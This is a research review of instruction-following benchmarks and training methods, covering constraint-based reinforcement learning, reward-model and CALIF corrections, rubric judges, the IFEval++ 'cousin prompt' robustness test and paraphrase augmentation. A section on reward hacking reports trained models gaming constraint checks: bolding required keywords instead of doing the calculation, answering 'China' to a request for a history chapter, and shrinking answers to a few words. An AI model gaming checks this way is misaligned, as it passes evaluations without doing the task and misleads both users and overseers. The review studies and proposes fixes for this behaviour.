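Constraint exercises account for only part of Rufus-Air's score on IFBench. The model already scored 63.8% after supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on reasoning and coding, before the stage devoted to following instructions. Reasoning probably helped, since a model can plan an answer and check it before giving the final version. But the fine-tuning data came from 17 public datasets, which may have contained constraints similar to those in IFBench. Chang and colleagues removed 130 examples that overlapped with the text of IFBench, but their search could not detect similar constraints worded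 differently.

The next stage used 14,000 prompts with two to six checkable constraints each, and 13,000 longer conversations. It raised the IFBench score to 77.8% and the score on a very different benchmark, *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), from 45.5% to 62.9%. *AdvancedIF* contains 1,645 conversations written by experts. Each conversation has a rubric, a list of criteria for the last answer, and many of the criteria require judgement. A language model grades the answer, which passes only if it meets every criterion. In late 2025, GPT-5 had the best result on this benchmark, 77.9%.

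The checkable constraints may have contributed little to the 17-point gain on AdvancedIF, so the gain is not clear evidence of general skill. The 13,000 conversations also had rubrics, and they covered the same abilities that AdvancedIF tests, such as remembering a condition from an earlier turn.

An experiment with IFTrain alone supports this explanation. In *LIFT*, a study from AI21 Labs, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on it with GRPO. The model's IFBench score rose from 27.0% to 43.0%, but its score fell from 39.2% to 37.4% on AdvancedIF and from 32.4% to 31.6% on ComplexBench, another benchmark with judged criteria. These drops are small, but both scores should have risen if the training had produced a broad ability to follow instructions.

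*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* reports a similar pattern for five models trained on checkable constraints. On three benchmarks with judged criteria, the training improved only 14 of 45 results. Most of the clear gains were on format, the criterion closest to the training constraints.

An IFBench score of 83% therefore shows that a model can satisfy most of the benchmark's constraints. It is much weaker evidence that the model can follow other kinds of constraints than it would have been in mid-2025, when developers had not yet had a chance to train for the benchmark. A new set of constraints, kept private until the test, would measure that broader ability better.

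### Answers that pass the checks and ignore the request

Constraint checks don't measure the quality of the answer, so a model rewarded only for passing them can earn the reward without doing the task, which is called reward hacking.

Pyatkin and colleagues describe one of their trained models' responses to a question about how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. The response also had to include at least 972 words, six highlighted sections, five uses of "interview" and four other keywords, including "shoulder". The model repeatedly wrote the keywords in bold and never attempted the calculation.

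The problem also showed up in AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model chooses between answers to ordinary requests. The Tülu 3 model scored 33.5 before training on constraints and 21.3 after it. Its scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics fell by only one or two points.

Goldstein and colleagues tracked this change during training on IFTrain by having Qwen2.5-7B answer prompts outside the training data every ten steps. The median answer length fell from 114 words at the start to 28.5 at step 180 and 18 at step 390. The typical reward had reached its maximum by step 180. By step 390, 38% of the answers earned at least 0.8 out of 1 with fewer than 30 words.

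One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternative history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word used more than four times. The model answered only "China" and earned the full reward. Another prompt asked for the number of solutions to an equation and required quotation marks nested three levels deep. The model wrote a series of numbers in quotation marks, counting up to 427.

Some of the fall in quality may come from the constraints themselves rather than the training. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* helps separate these causes. The researchers trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and had GPT-5.6 Sol rate how well each answer handled the request, from 1 to 10. On IFBench, the share of prompts whose constraints the models satisfied rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while the average rating fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

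On prompts where a model had satisfied the constraints both before and after training, the rating still fell by 1.26 points. The original model had given a better answer under the same constraints, so the training must have caused the fall. On prompts where the model failed before training and passed afterwards, the rating fell by 2.05 points, and some of that may be due to the constraints.

Larger models can produce the same kind of answer. Given a request on its own, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote an explanation that three judges rated 9.33 on average. When the request also required exactly five numbers, it wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which counts as a success on IFBench, but the average rating fell to 2.00.

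Training on constraints can also interfere with other skills. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* found that models trained on IFTrain increasingly gave direct answers to mathematics problems instead of working through them. They became less likely to reach a correct solution, even with 32 attempts at each problem. Later training on mathematics improved the results, but most prompts soon produced either all correct or all wrong answers, which gave GRPO little training signal. Chang and colleagues trained their model on reasoning first and saw no such loss, but their model, data and rewards also differed.

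### Adding a score for quality

Pyatkin and colleagues tried to correct the problem by adding a reward model, which scores how well an answer responds to the whole prompt. In their formula, V is the reward from the constraint checks and S is the reward model's score:

| Result of the checks | Score from the reward model | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| V above 0 | S above 7 | V + 1 |
| V above 0 | S of 7 or less | V − 0.5 |
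| V of 0 or less | Any | V |

They chose 7 because it was about the average score. Suppose a prompt has three constraints, each worth one point. An answer that satisfies all three but ignores the request gets 2.5. An answer that satisfies two and responds well gets 3. Many users would also prefer the second answer, but someone whose software accepts only a certain format might not.

The table compares the results for the Tülu 3 model.

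| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on constraints | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Constraint checks only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Checks and reward model | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

The combined reward prevented most of the drop in AlpacaEval scores. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the resulting model's scores on constraints as slightly lower, but its gain on IFBench was 4.5 points instead of 19.1. They generated 8 answers per prompt instead of 16 and stopped this run after 1,100 steps, so longer training might have reduced the difference.

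Instead of a second model, the CALIF method from *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* uses a frozen copy of the model from before the training. The copy calculates how probable an answer would be if the prompt contained only the request, without the constraints. For example, the single word "China" is a very improbable response to a request for a chapter of a history, so its low probability shows that something is wrong.

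Directly rewarding high probability causes a different failure. When the researchers tried it, a small model learned to write long, repetitive answers, because repeated text is easy to predict. Its average answer grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and its quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

CALIF therefore sets a lower and an upper probability limit for each prompt. The lower limit is the probability of an answer the original model wrote when given the constraints, and the upper limit is the probability of an answer it wrote without them. An answer whose probability falls between the limits gets a bonus of 0.1 if it satisfies at least one constraint. An answer below the lower limit keeps its ordinary reward, and one above the upper limit gets no reward.

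Across the five models, CALIF raised the share of IFBench prompts satisfied from 27.0% to 34.6% and kept the quality rating at about its original level, 4.59. This gain was a little over two fifths of the gain from using constraint checks alone. As with the reward model, protecting answer quality meant a smaller improvement on the constraints.

### Putting the content into the constraints

Goldstein and colleagues made content part of the list of conditions, whereas a general quality score does not specify what a particular answer should contain. Their training set, LIFT-Train, consists of requests to write a document on a given topic. Most include an outline, with separate constraints for each section. One section might have to be in German, use the word "tournament" three times and explain the origins of the ice hockey world championships.

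Programs check the language and the word count, and a language model judges whether the section covers the required content. When a request includes an outline, following the outline counts for 10% of the reward and meeting the constraints within the sections counts for 90%. A model that produces the right format without writing about the topic gets very little reward.

When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on this set, the median answer stayed between 389 and 533.5 words, and no high-scoring answer had fewer than 30 words. These lengths can't be compared directly with those from IFTrain, because a document is naturally longer than the answer to a typical chat request. So they also trained on requests without outlines, worded more like those in IFTrain, and again saw no collapse in length. The topics still differed between the two sets, but the result supports their view that grading the content prevented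 the collapse.

LIFT-Train raised the model's score on its own benchmark from 42.3% to 82.2% but helped only slightly with other kinds of request. Scores rose by 0.8 points on IFBench, 0.9 on AdvancedIF and 0.3 on ComplexBench, though LIFT-Train did avoid the harm that IFTrain caused.

The judge was also too lenient. It accepted 45 of the 78 answers that human graders had rejected, even when given only the relevant part of each document. When it had to find that part in the full text, it accepted 68. A model trained for longer might learn to exploit this leniency.

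In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) divided the checking in a similar way. Programs checked length, format and keywords, and QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason, judged everything else, including style and content. The reward was the average of the two results. Their 22,000 training prompts had about six constraints each, and more than three quarters of the constraints needed the model to judge them.

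The Tülu 3 model was trained with different rewards, starting from its supervised fine-tuning stage, to find out what each part contributed. Multi-IF is a benchmark of multi-turn conversations in several languages, and CFBench covers a wide range of constraints.

| Reward | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
| Programs only | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |
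| Judge only, for all constraints | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| Programs and judge | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |

The combination did best on all three. With programs alone, the CFBench score fell below its starting point. This is partly due to the data, since the programs didn't check most of the constraints in each prompt. Programs are still better for the constraints they can check, because the judge made many mistakes on keywords and lengths.

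Unlike training on constraint checks alone, which lowered scores on AlpacaEval 2, this training raised the model's score from 7.9 to 22.0. However, the model started much lower than the one in Pyatkin and colleagues' experiment, so it had more room to improve. A second model's score fell slightly, from 16.6 to 15.5. The main disadvantage was that waiting for QwQ-32B took up about 80% of the time for each training step, although a smaller judge trained on its verdicts achieved most of the same gains.

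For AdvancedIF, He and colleagues at Meta went further and used a judge for the whole rubric. They trained one model on expert examples to write rubrics and another on human gradings to grade answers. They also added criteria to the reward to discourage hacking. This raised the AdvancedIF score of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick by 6.7 points. The approach can cover almost any condition a user might state, but it depends on expert examples and a reliable grader.

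A rubric with too many criteria can also encourage the wrong behaviour. When Chang and colleagues included criteria for desirable but optional content, with about ten criteria per prompt, their model wrote long, redundant answers to cover as many as possible. When they used only the necessary criteria, its answers became shorter during training. They regard this as a sign of precision and report no serious hacking. Given the IFTrain results, shorter answers could also be a warning sign, and they did not separately measure answer quality before and after this stage.

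### One wording for each constraint

None of these experiments shows how well a trained model follows a constraint when it is reworded. IFTrain and IFBench each provide one template per constraint, with blanks for the values. When a model trained on IFTrain is tested on IFBench, the constraint is new and the wording usually is too, so a failure could come from either. IFEval tests each request in only one wording, so a model whose score rises from 82% to 92% could still score much lower on the same requests reworded.

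The same is true of the benchmarks with judged criteria. Experts wrote the conversations in AdvancedIF in their own words, which makes the language more varied, but each conversation appears only once.

Goldstein and colleagues built an option to reword the constraints in LIFT but left it off for the published data. They also tried having a language model rewrite the opening of each prompt more naturally. Sometimes the model followed the constraints instead of rewriting the request. For example, if the prompt asked for a document in capital letters, the model returned the rewritten request in capitals.

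Testing whether a model still follows a checkable constraint when it is reworded would be fairly simple, since the same program can score the answers to a request and to its paraphrase. Paraphrases would also work in training, because the reward depends on the limit the program checks, not on the request's wording.

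## IFEval++: ten closely related versions of each request

IFEval++ tests whether a model that follows a request also follows close variants of it. Dong and colleagues built it by adding nine variants, which they call cousin prompts, to each of IFEval's 541 prompts. Three cousins reword the request, three add a harmless condition, and three change a value or the task.

The project grew out of the word-count pilot described earlier, in which changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could make Qwen3-8B fail in many cases. Dong and colleagues had GPT-5-mini turn the 48 prompts into templates, then filled these with each of "at least", "at most" and "around", combined with every multiple of ten from 50 to 800, which produced 10,944 prompts. Qwen3-8B was least reliable with "around". Qwen3-32B, which is four times as large, was also unstable.

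### Writing and checking the cousin prompts

A language model wrote the cousins. Its input included the original prompt, the code that checks the answers and the settings for that code. The table shows one cousin of each type, all based on the request for a blog post about sleep.

| Version | Request | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A blog post with at least 400 words | At least 400 words |
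| Rewording | A "blog-style article" that "should be at least 400 words long" | At least 400 words |
| Extra condition | The original, plus plain text with a blank line between paragraphs | At least 400 words |
| Changed value | A blog post with around 450 words | Around 450 words |

When rewording a request, the model had to keep every number, link and formatting rule unchanged and add no new conditions. When adding a condition, it copied the original request and appended one sentence about format. The program checks only whether the answer satisfies the original constraints.

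The last type usually changes a number or a keyword. Some constraints, such as the JSON requirement, have nothing to adjust, so the model changed the task instead. These cousins are often harder than the originals because the model was told to write "more challenging" versions. In the example, a 600-word post satisfies "at least 400" but not "around 450". A failure on one may therefore reflect a harder request rather than inconsistency.

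GPT-5-mini then checked every cousin prompt. It had to reject a prompt if the wording did not match the program's settings, if no answer in the requested format could pass, or if two conditions contradicted each other. Dong and colleagues tested this checker on prompts they had deliberately made faulty. It caught 898 of the 900 they used while refining its instructions and 2,997 of another 3,000.

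Deliberate errors may be easier to spot than accidental ones, and even a few missed errors would matter. If a random 1% of the cousins were faulty, about 9% of the 541 cases would contain at least one. Dong and colleagues point out that GPT-5 passed all ten versions in 78.4% of cases, which would be impossible if faults were common. But faulty cousins could still explain some of the cases where it failed at least one version.

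They also repaired errors in IFEval itself, which affected 49 prompts. One prompt asked for the letter "o" at least six times, but the checking program required fewer than six. Others told the model to repeat a text containing commas and also to avoid commas. Because of these repairs, their IFEval scores are not exactly comparable with those in other papers.

### All ten or nothing

The benchmark's main score, reliable@k, is the share of cases in which a model passes all k versions of a request. With k = 10, a model that passes only nine versions gets no credit for that case. With k = 1, the only version is the original, so reliable@1 is ordinary accuracy. Dong and colleagues used IFEval's strict prompt-level score.

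They tested 46 models, 20 proprietary and 26 open. The table shows four models' results as percentages. Each of the three middle columns covers the original and the three cousins of one type.

| Model | Original | With rewordings | With extra conditions | With changed values or tasks | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 86.5 | 88.7 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6 | 79.5 | 72.8 | 69.9 | 58.8 |
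| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 61.6 | 48.4 | 41.0 | 37.8 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0 | 41.4 | 33.3 | 34.2 | 22.2 |

GPT-5 had the best result and Qwen3-0.6B the worst. Dong and colleagues report the falls as a share of the starting score: 18.3% for GPT-5 and 61.8% for Qwen3-0.6B. In percentage points, the falls are 17.5 and 35.8.

Rewording reduced performance the least for all four models in the table. A reworded request calls for the same answer, while an extra condition gives the model more to do and a changed value is often harder to satisfy.

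Accuracy on the original requests does not fully predict reliable@10. Google's Gemma 3 27B was 17th among the open models on IFEval but seventh on IFEval++. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B was the best open model, with 71.0%. Its predecessor of the same size scored 57.1%, so the difference must come from training. Llama 3.3 doesn't write out its reasoning before answering, so a model can do well on this test without doing that.

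All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores do not indicate how well current models would do. Wording still has an effect, though, as Zhan and colleagues found in word-count experiments that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

### How much of the fall comes from wording

Passing all ten versions of a request is harder than passing one, even if wording has no effect. If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance of passing each version, independently of the others, it would pass all ten for about 66% of requests (0.959¹⁰) and a given four for about 85% (0.959⁴). It actually passed all ten for 78.4% of requests, and the original with its three rewordings for 90.4%. Its failures are therefore clustered in some requests that it fails in several versions, while it passes every version of most requests.

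At the opposite extreme, a model would either pass every version of a request or fail every version, so its reliable@10 would equal its accuracy. Real models fall between these extremes, so we should expect some drop from accuracy to reliable@10. To judge how much of the drop comes from changing the prompt, we need to know how often a model fails when it receives the same prompt ten times.

Dong and colleagues measured this for four open models. They had each model answer every original prompt ten times, choosing tokens at random according to their probabilities, and counted the prompts on which all ten answers passed.

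| Model | Original, one answer | Original, ten answers | Ten cousins, one answer each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0 | 53.0 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2 | 67.0 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6 | 71.0 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1 | 85.6 | 71.0 |

Repeating the same prompt produced more than half of the drop seen with the cousin prompts for the three Qwen models, and a little under a third for Llama 3.3. The comparison is not exact, because the models sampled tokens randomly in the repeated runs, while in the main test they always chose the most probable token and would have given the same answer to the same prompt. Still, a large part of the headline drop can occur without any change to the prompt.

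The rest of the drop includes the effect of extra conditions and harder values, so it isn't a paraphrase gap either. A fair control for the rewordings would be to have the model answer the original prompt four times, but Dong and colleagues do not report that result. For Qwen3-8B, it should lie between the 71.0% for ten answers and the 87.6% for one. The model's score on the original and three rewordings was 79.5%, which is also in that range, so the published results cannot show whether rewording the prompt lowered the score more than repeating it would have.

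The rates of passing both wordings set an upper limit on the paraphrase gap. GPT-5 passed both the original and one rewording in 93.3% of cases, so its accuracy on that rewording was at least 93.3%. Since its accuracy on the originals was 95.9%, it lost at most 2.6 points. It may have lost nothing, because it could also have passed the rewordings of some requests it failed in the original. The same calculation gives a maximum loss of 4.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 10.5 for Qwen3-0.6B.

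For a user who sends only one version of a request, average accuracy is more informative than reliable@10. Dong and colleagues don't give an overall average for the cousins, but they do give scores for each type of constraint. They label these scores as accuracy, although the numbers fit an average over all ten versions. For example, GPT-5 scores 88.8% on JSON. There are apparently 17 JSON cases, which makes 170 prompts across the ten versions, and 88.8% matches 151 out of 170 but no whole number out of 17. An unweighted average over the 25 types gives GPT-5 about 96% per version, compared with about 83% for passing all ten.

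### Which constraints are least reliable

The breakdown by constraint covers six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. The table gives the averages across all six for some of the constraints.

| Constraint | Average over ten versions | All ten versions passed |
|---|---|---|
| Title in double angle brackets | 99.1 | 96.0 |
| No commas | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Forbidden words | 94.3 | 69.8 |
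| JSON | 92.5 | 56.8 |
| Number of words | 89.7 | 63.3 |
| Capital letters only | 79.7 | 38.7 |

A model has to supply a title only once, but a single slip anywhere in the answer can break a ban on certain words or a requirement for capitals. Dong and colleagues suggest that models may not have learned which tokens contain lower-case letters. The program also checks that the capitalised answer is in English, so some failures may be unrelated to capitals.

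On average, the models produced valid JSON more often than they met word-count requirements, but they were less likely to succeed on all ten versions of a JSON request. Their JSON failures must therefore have been spread over a larger share of the cases than their word-count failures. With only about 17 JSON cases, though, one case changes a model's all-ten score by almost six points.

GPT-5 did much better than the other models on word counts, a constraint that caused trouble in the pilot. It passed all ten versions in 88% of cases, compared with 40% for Qwen3-32B. On JSON, however, GPT-5 passed all ten versions in only 52.9% of cases, slightly below the six-model average.

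### Two tests of rewording alone

In *RAIN-Merging*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the average effect of rewording more directly, though they mainly wanted to make reasoning models better at following instructions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solves difficult problems but often ignores the requested format, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct follows instructions better but reasons less well. They scaled the changes that instruction tuning had made to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's parameters and added them to the reasoning model.

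Simply adding all the changes can damage the markers that separate the model's reasoning from its answer, so Huang and colleagues first removed the part of each change that would affect the model's output at those markers. They then gave more weight to the parts of the network that depended most on the instruction while producing the relevant parts of the answer. This raised the reasoning model's IFEval score from 55.5% to 63.2%, still below the instruction-tuned model's 70.4%.

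In a separate test, they compared the original wording of 200 IFEval prompts with paraphrases.

| Model | Original wording (%) | Paraphrases (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.7 | 64.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 57.9 | 50.9 |
| Merged model | 61.3 | 61.8 |

With 200 prompts, the instruction-tuned model's loss of about 1.5 points and the merged model's gain of half a point are too small to mean much. The reasoning model's loss of 7 points is harder to dismiss and suggests that skill at reasoning does not by itself make a model less sensitive to wording, though this is only one small model.

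Huang and colleagues used 365 examples based on IFEval prompts to choose the weights for the merger, so the test was not fully separate from the data behind the method. This makes the merged model's stability less convincing. The overlap is less of a risk than it would be with fine-tuning, because the examples only determined how strongly to apply existing changes. But paraphrases of prompts from another source would be a better test.

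A wording can also fail almost completely even when the average gap is small. In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury gave eight small open models one task in four wordings. The models had to sort 4,000 news items into four categories and return a JSON object for each, with the category, a short quotation and three key phrases from the text. The table shows how often three of the models produced usable JSON, including JSON with extra text around it.

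| Model | Original wording (%) | Rewording 1 (%) | Rewording 2 (%) | Rewording 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97.1 | 96.0 | 97.5 | 96.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.6 | 31.2 | 97.9 | 30.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 94.7 | 14.8 | 27.8 | 96.0 |

Chance cannot explain these drops. Maiti and Chowdhury ran every prompt three times, and with the original wording Qwen2.5-7B produced usable JSON in all three runs for 98.4% of the news items. The model also still understood the task, since with each rewording it chose the same category as with the original for about 95% of the items.

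The rewordings were not perfect paraphrases, however. The original wording and rewording 2 tell the model to give the three key phrases as a "list". Rewordings 1 and 3 leave that word out, and Qwen2.5-7B failed with only those two. In the example that Maiti and Chowdhury print, the model wrote the phrases one after another without the brackets that make a list in JSON. The missing word may have caused many of Qwen2.5-7B's failures, but it cannot explain Llama-3-8B's results, since that model did badly with rewording 2 and well with rewording 3.

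Qwen2.5-7B lost only about 1.5 points when Huang and colleagues paraphrased 200 different requests, but here it lost two thirds of its usable answers with certain wordings of one request. A developer who sends the same prompt thousands of times a day needs to know about drops like the second. Zhan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the average score over several wordings, the score for the worst wording, and the gap between the best and the worst. Unlike reliable@k, these figures would distinguish a model that does slightly worse with every new wording from one that fails badly with a few.

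### More reasoning and more attempts

To try to make models more reliable, Dong and colleagues added a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the user's request) describing the model as highly skilled at following instructions. This did not improve reliable@10. System prompts that described the user's profession and interests lowered it by as much as 8.2%, although the effect depended on the model.

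Dong and colleagues also asked two Qwen models to rate from 0 to 9 how confident they were of following a prompt. The ratings predicted success little better than guessing. A probe of the models' internal activations predicted it better, but not well enough to rely on.

More reasoning before the answer usually helped. The researchers varied the amount of reasoning for four models and saw the clearest improvement in GPT-5-mini, though Qwen3-32B became less reliable with more reasoning. After reading the models' reasoning, they concluded that it helped the models work out what the user wanted and adjust their answers.

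The most effective method was to generate several answers and use a program to choose one. A model passed a case if, for each of the ten versions of the request, at least one of its answers satisfied the constraints. With three answers per prompt, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B both scored higher than Llama 3.3 70B did with one. Scores stopped rising at about 12 answers, presumably because the remaining failures were on prompts that the model almost never got right.

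The experiment assumes that the system can recognise a correct answer, because the program that chose the answers applied the same checks as the benchmark, with the right settings already in place. In ordinary use, a system would first have to work out the limit, such as "at most 600 words", from the user's words. If it misread the limit, it would reliably choose the wrong answer. Jie and colleagues' extractor did this for length limits, and Dong and colleagues suggest using a language model to extract other format requirements. Extraction would not help with constraints that need judgement, such as a funny tone.

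### Fine-tuning on cousin prompts

Dong and colleagues also tried to improve the model. They made a second set of cousins from the IFEval prompts, with up to 16 rewordings of each original and five cousins of each other type. They deleted any prompt that exactly matched one in IFEval++ and ran the rest through the checker. To obtain good answers, they had Llama 3.3 70B answer each remaining prompt 16 times and kept only prompts with at least one passing answer. This left 6,623 prompts, about 12 for each original.

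Dong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on these cousin prompts and, for comparison, on the same amount of Alpaca data. Training on the cousin prompts raised reliable@10 from 34.8% to above 45% after 200 steps, while training on Alpaca lowered it slightly. They conclude that closely related examples improve reliability more than a larger quantity of general data does.

The gain is weak evidence that the model would do better on new requests, because the researchers removed only training prompts that exactly matched a test prompt. A training prompt that asks for "an article on sleeping well, 400 words minimum" would stay in the training data even though the test asks for the same article in slightly different words. The model could therefore have seen a passing answer to nearly every request in the test. The researchers did not test it on requests from outside IFEval.

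Alpaca is also a weak comparison. Most of its requests have no constraints like those in IFEval, while every cousin prompt has at least one and comes with an answer that satisfies it. The model may have improved only because it practised following constraints, with no added benefit from the variation between cousins. Training a second model on the same number of constraint prompts, with only one version of each request, could test this.

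The researchers also used the cousins for preference training with DPO, which did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. They suspect that DPO penalised rejected answers that had satisfied some of the constraints. The choice of rejected answers may also have taught the model the wrong behaviour. When all 16 answers passed, the longest was rejected, so for a request with a minimum length, a correct answer would be penalised for being long.

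A better test of fine-tuning would split the original requests into two groups before anyone wrote the related versions. The model would train on all the versions of the requests in one group and be tested on all the versions of those in the other, so that it could not benefit from having practised the same task.

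## Adding paraphrases to the training data

Paraphrase augmentation means adding reworded copies of training requests while keeping the desired answer the same. Dong and colleagues found that a model became more reliable after they fine-tuned it on cousin prompts, but their experiment could not show whether the varied wording was the reason. Testing this requires training two models on the same tasks and answers, one with a single wording per task and the other with several. The clearest comparisons come from a model that grades eye disease and robots that follow written commands, rather than from ordinary chat. In both fields, a program can check whether the model succeeded, and the right answer stays the same when the wording changes.

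### From one request to several

Suppose a training example pairs the instruction "Summarise this article in at most 100 words" with a good 96-word summary. A language model writes candidate rewordings, such as "Give me a summary of this article, no longer than 100 words" and "Sum up this article in about 100 words." A filter should reject the "about" version because it changes the limit. The developer then pairs the other version with the same summary.

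The developer can add the paraphrases as extra examples or replace an example's original wording with a randomly chosen paraphrase each time it comes up in training. Keeping some originals means the model still trains on the usual wording. Finally, the developer tests the model on paraphrases from a different source, ideally people, because the model may have learned patterns specific to the generator that produced its training paraphrases.

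Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) document these steps for 40 commands to a simulated robot arm in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*. Claude Opus 5 wrote ten candidates for each command in each of five styles, ranging from swapped synonyms to completely restructured sentences. Claude Sonnet 5 compared every candidate with its original and rejected 115 of the 2,000. An automatic measure of similarity in meaning rejected only three more. It would have accepted a candidate that replaced placing an object with dropping it, which scored 0.93 out of 1. A program then kept seven of the remaining candidates per style, choosing ones that differed from each other as much as possible.

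One of the researchers later read 240 of the accepted paraphrases and judged that 78 of them, about a third, changed the task. This is one person's judgment and may have been strict, but it suggests that a second language model is not a sufficient filter, even when that model is told to reject any change in meaning.

### Why it can work and how it can fail

If every training example of a task has the same wording, a model can reduce its loss by memorising the link between that exact wording and the answer. Li and colleagues measured this effect in OpenVLA, a robot model trained on only one command per task. Its loss on the right action was 0.0002 per token with the original command (a probability of 99.98%) and 2.68 with a paraphrase (about 7%).

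When the training data pairs several wordings with the same answer, a rule tied to one wording no longer fits all the examples. The model can still predict the answer from what the wordings share, which is mostly the content, such as which object to move, where to put it, or how many words to write.

The case for adding paraphrases assumes that they mean the same thing as the original instruction. If a filter accepts "about 100 words" as a paraphrase of "at most 100 words", training teaches the model that the two are interchangeable. Careless paraphrases could teach it to ignore differences that matter to users.

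The paraphrases also have to vary the wording of the constraint itself. If every version contains "100 words", the model doesn't train on "a hundred words", however much the rest of the sentence changes. Jie and colleagues' length templates had this weakness because most of them stated the limit in nearly the same words.

### Reworded case notes

In *RetiJev*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to choose among listed answers to questions about eye disease. To make a grading question, a program chose the patient's findings, such as the number of haemorrhages in the retina, and calculated the grade from published criteria. A language model then turned the findings into a clinical note without seeing the grade.

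To check the note, a separate call to a language model extracted the findings from it, and the note stayed in the data only if every value matched the original. This is stricter than asking a model whether two texts mean the same thing, because it compares specific values. The same check would also suit requests with verifiable constraints. A program could extract "at most", "100" and "words" from each paraphrase and compare them with the settings for the original request.

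In a pilot experiment on three grading systems, Liu and colleagues trained two 0.8-billion-parameter models, one on standard notes only and the other on the same notes plus one paraphrase of each. The table shows their accuracy on new cases, alongside that of two general models not trained on these notes, Qwen3.8-27B and Jev 1.13 (a commercial model that scores listed answers).

| Test notes | Trained on standard notes | Trained with paraphrases | Qwen3.8-27B | Jev 1.13 |
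|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.6 | 99.9 | 87.2 | 92.7 |
| Paraphrases from the same generator | 83.0 | 99.5 | 84.7 | 93.1 |
| Paraphrases from a new generator | 78.1 | 97.4 | 83.3 | 92.0 |

The model trained on standard notes beat both general models on familiar wording but fell behind both when the wording changed. The general models lost at most 4 points on the paraphrases, which suggests that the paraphrases were not much harder. Adding one paraphrase per case to the training data removed most of the trained model's drop.

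The augmented model was trained on twice as many notes as the other model, and the experiment had no control trained on extra standard notes. But the extra training alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because the other model had already reached 99.6% on standard notes and had little left to learn from them.

The augmented model scored 2.1 points lower on paraphrases from a new generator than on those from the generator used in training. The general models also lost between 1.1 and 1.4 points, so the generator's style can explain only part of this drop. The effect of style is clearer in the final models, which cover 11 grading systems. The smallest of these scored 99.1% on paraphrases from the training generator and 95.9% on notes from a new one, while the general models lost less than a point.

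In this experiment, the facts of the case were reworded but the question was not, so the results do not show that the model would follow a reworded instruction. The model also chose from a list instead of writing an answer that had to meet a constraint. The explanation for the failure should still apply to instructions. When all the training text comes from one source, a model can learn to depend on that source's phrasing, and a near-perfect score on the same phrasing does not reveal this dependence. A finding in a case note also resembles a limit in a request, because in both the model has to identify the same value when the sentence is structured differently.

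### Training on damaged instructions

Good paraphrases take some effort to produce. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) tried an easier way to vary instructions, by damaging them. Their programs deleted, shuffled, replaced or inserted words, removed common words such as "the", or added spelling mistakes. Most of these changes affected about a quarter of the words. For instance, shuffling turned "Rewrite the given paragraph in a shorter, easier to understand form" into "Rewrite shorter given paragraph in a easier, the to understand form."

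They combined three public datasets, totaling 122,806 examples, and tuned four base models on versions in which none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the instructions were damaged. They left the answers unchanged. The table shows accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, when all the test instructions were damaged too.

| Model | Untuned | Clean instructions | Half damaged | All damaged |
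|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.9 | 50.6 | 54.8 | 53.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.0 | 56.5 | 56.7 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68.1 | 70.8 | 70.6 | 70.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 68.1 | 70.1 | 70.6 | 70.8 |

Only Qwen2.5-7B shows a difference of more than a point between clean and damaged training. Tuning on clean data made this model worse than it had been before tuning, and using damaged data prevented that decline but did not improve the model.

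After clean tuning, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.6% on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, with intact instructions, 12.6% when a quarter of the instructions were damaged, and 44.6% when all of them were. Damaging more instructions should not raise the score, so a fault in the scoring or the setup seems more likely than a real effect.

Training on damaged instructions did little harm to performance on intact ones, which fits the earlier evidence that models can often infer a task from the rest of the prompt. On BIG-Bench Hard, where prompts included three worked examples, a version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.3% after training on instructions with all their words shuffled and 60.9% after training on intact instructions. The difference is about as large as the variation between runs.

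Damaging the wording of a request is much riskier when the request contains a constraint. Deleting words from "at most 100 words" may remove the number, so the model is trained to keep to a limit that is no longer in the request. Replacing a word may turn "most" into "least". Spelling mistakes are safer, as long as they don't change the numbers.

### Robot commands with a fixed right action

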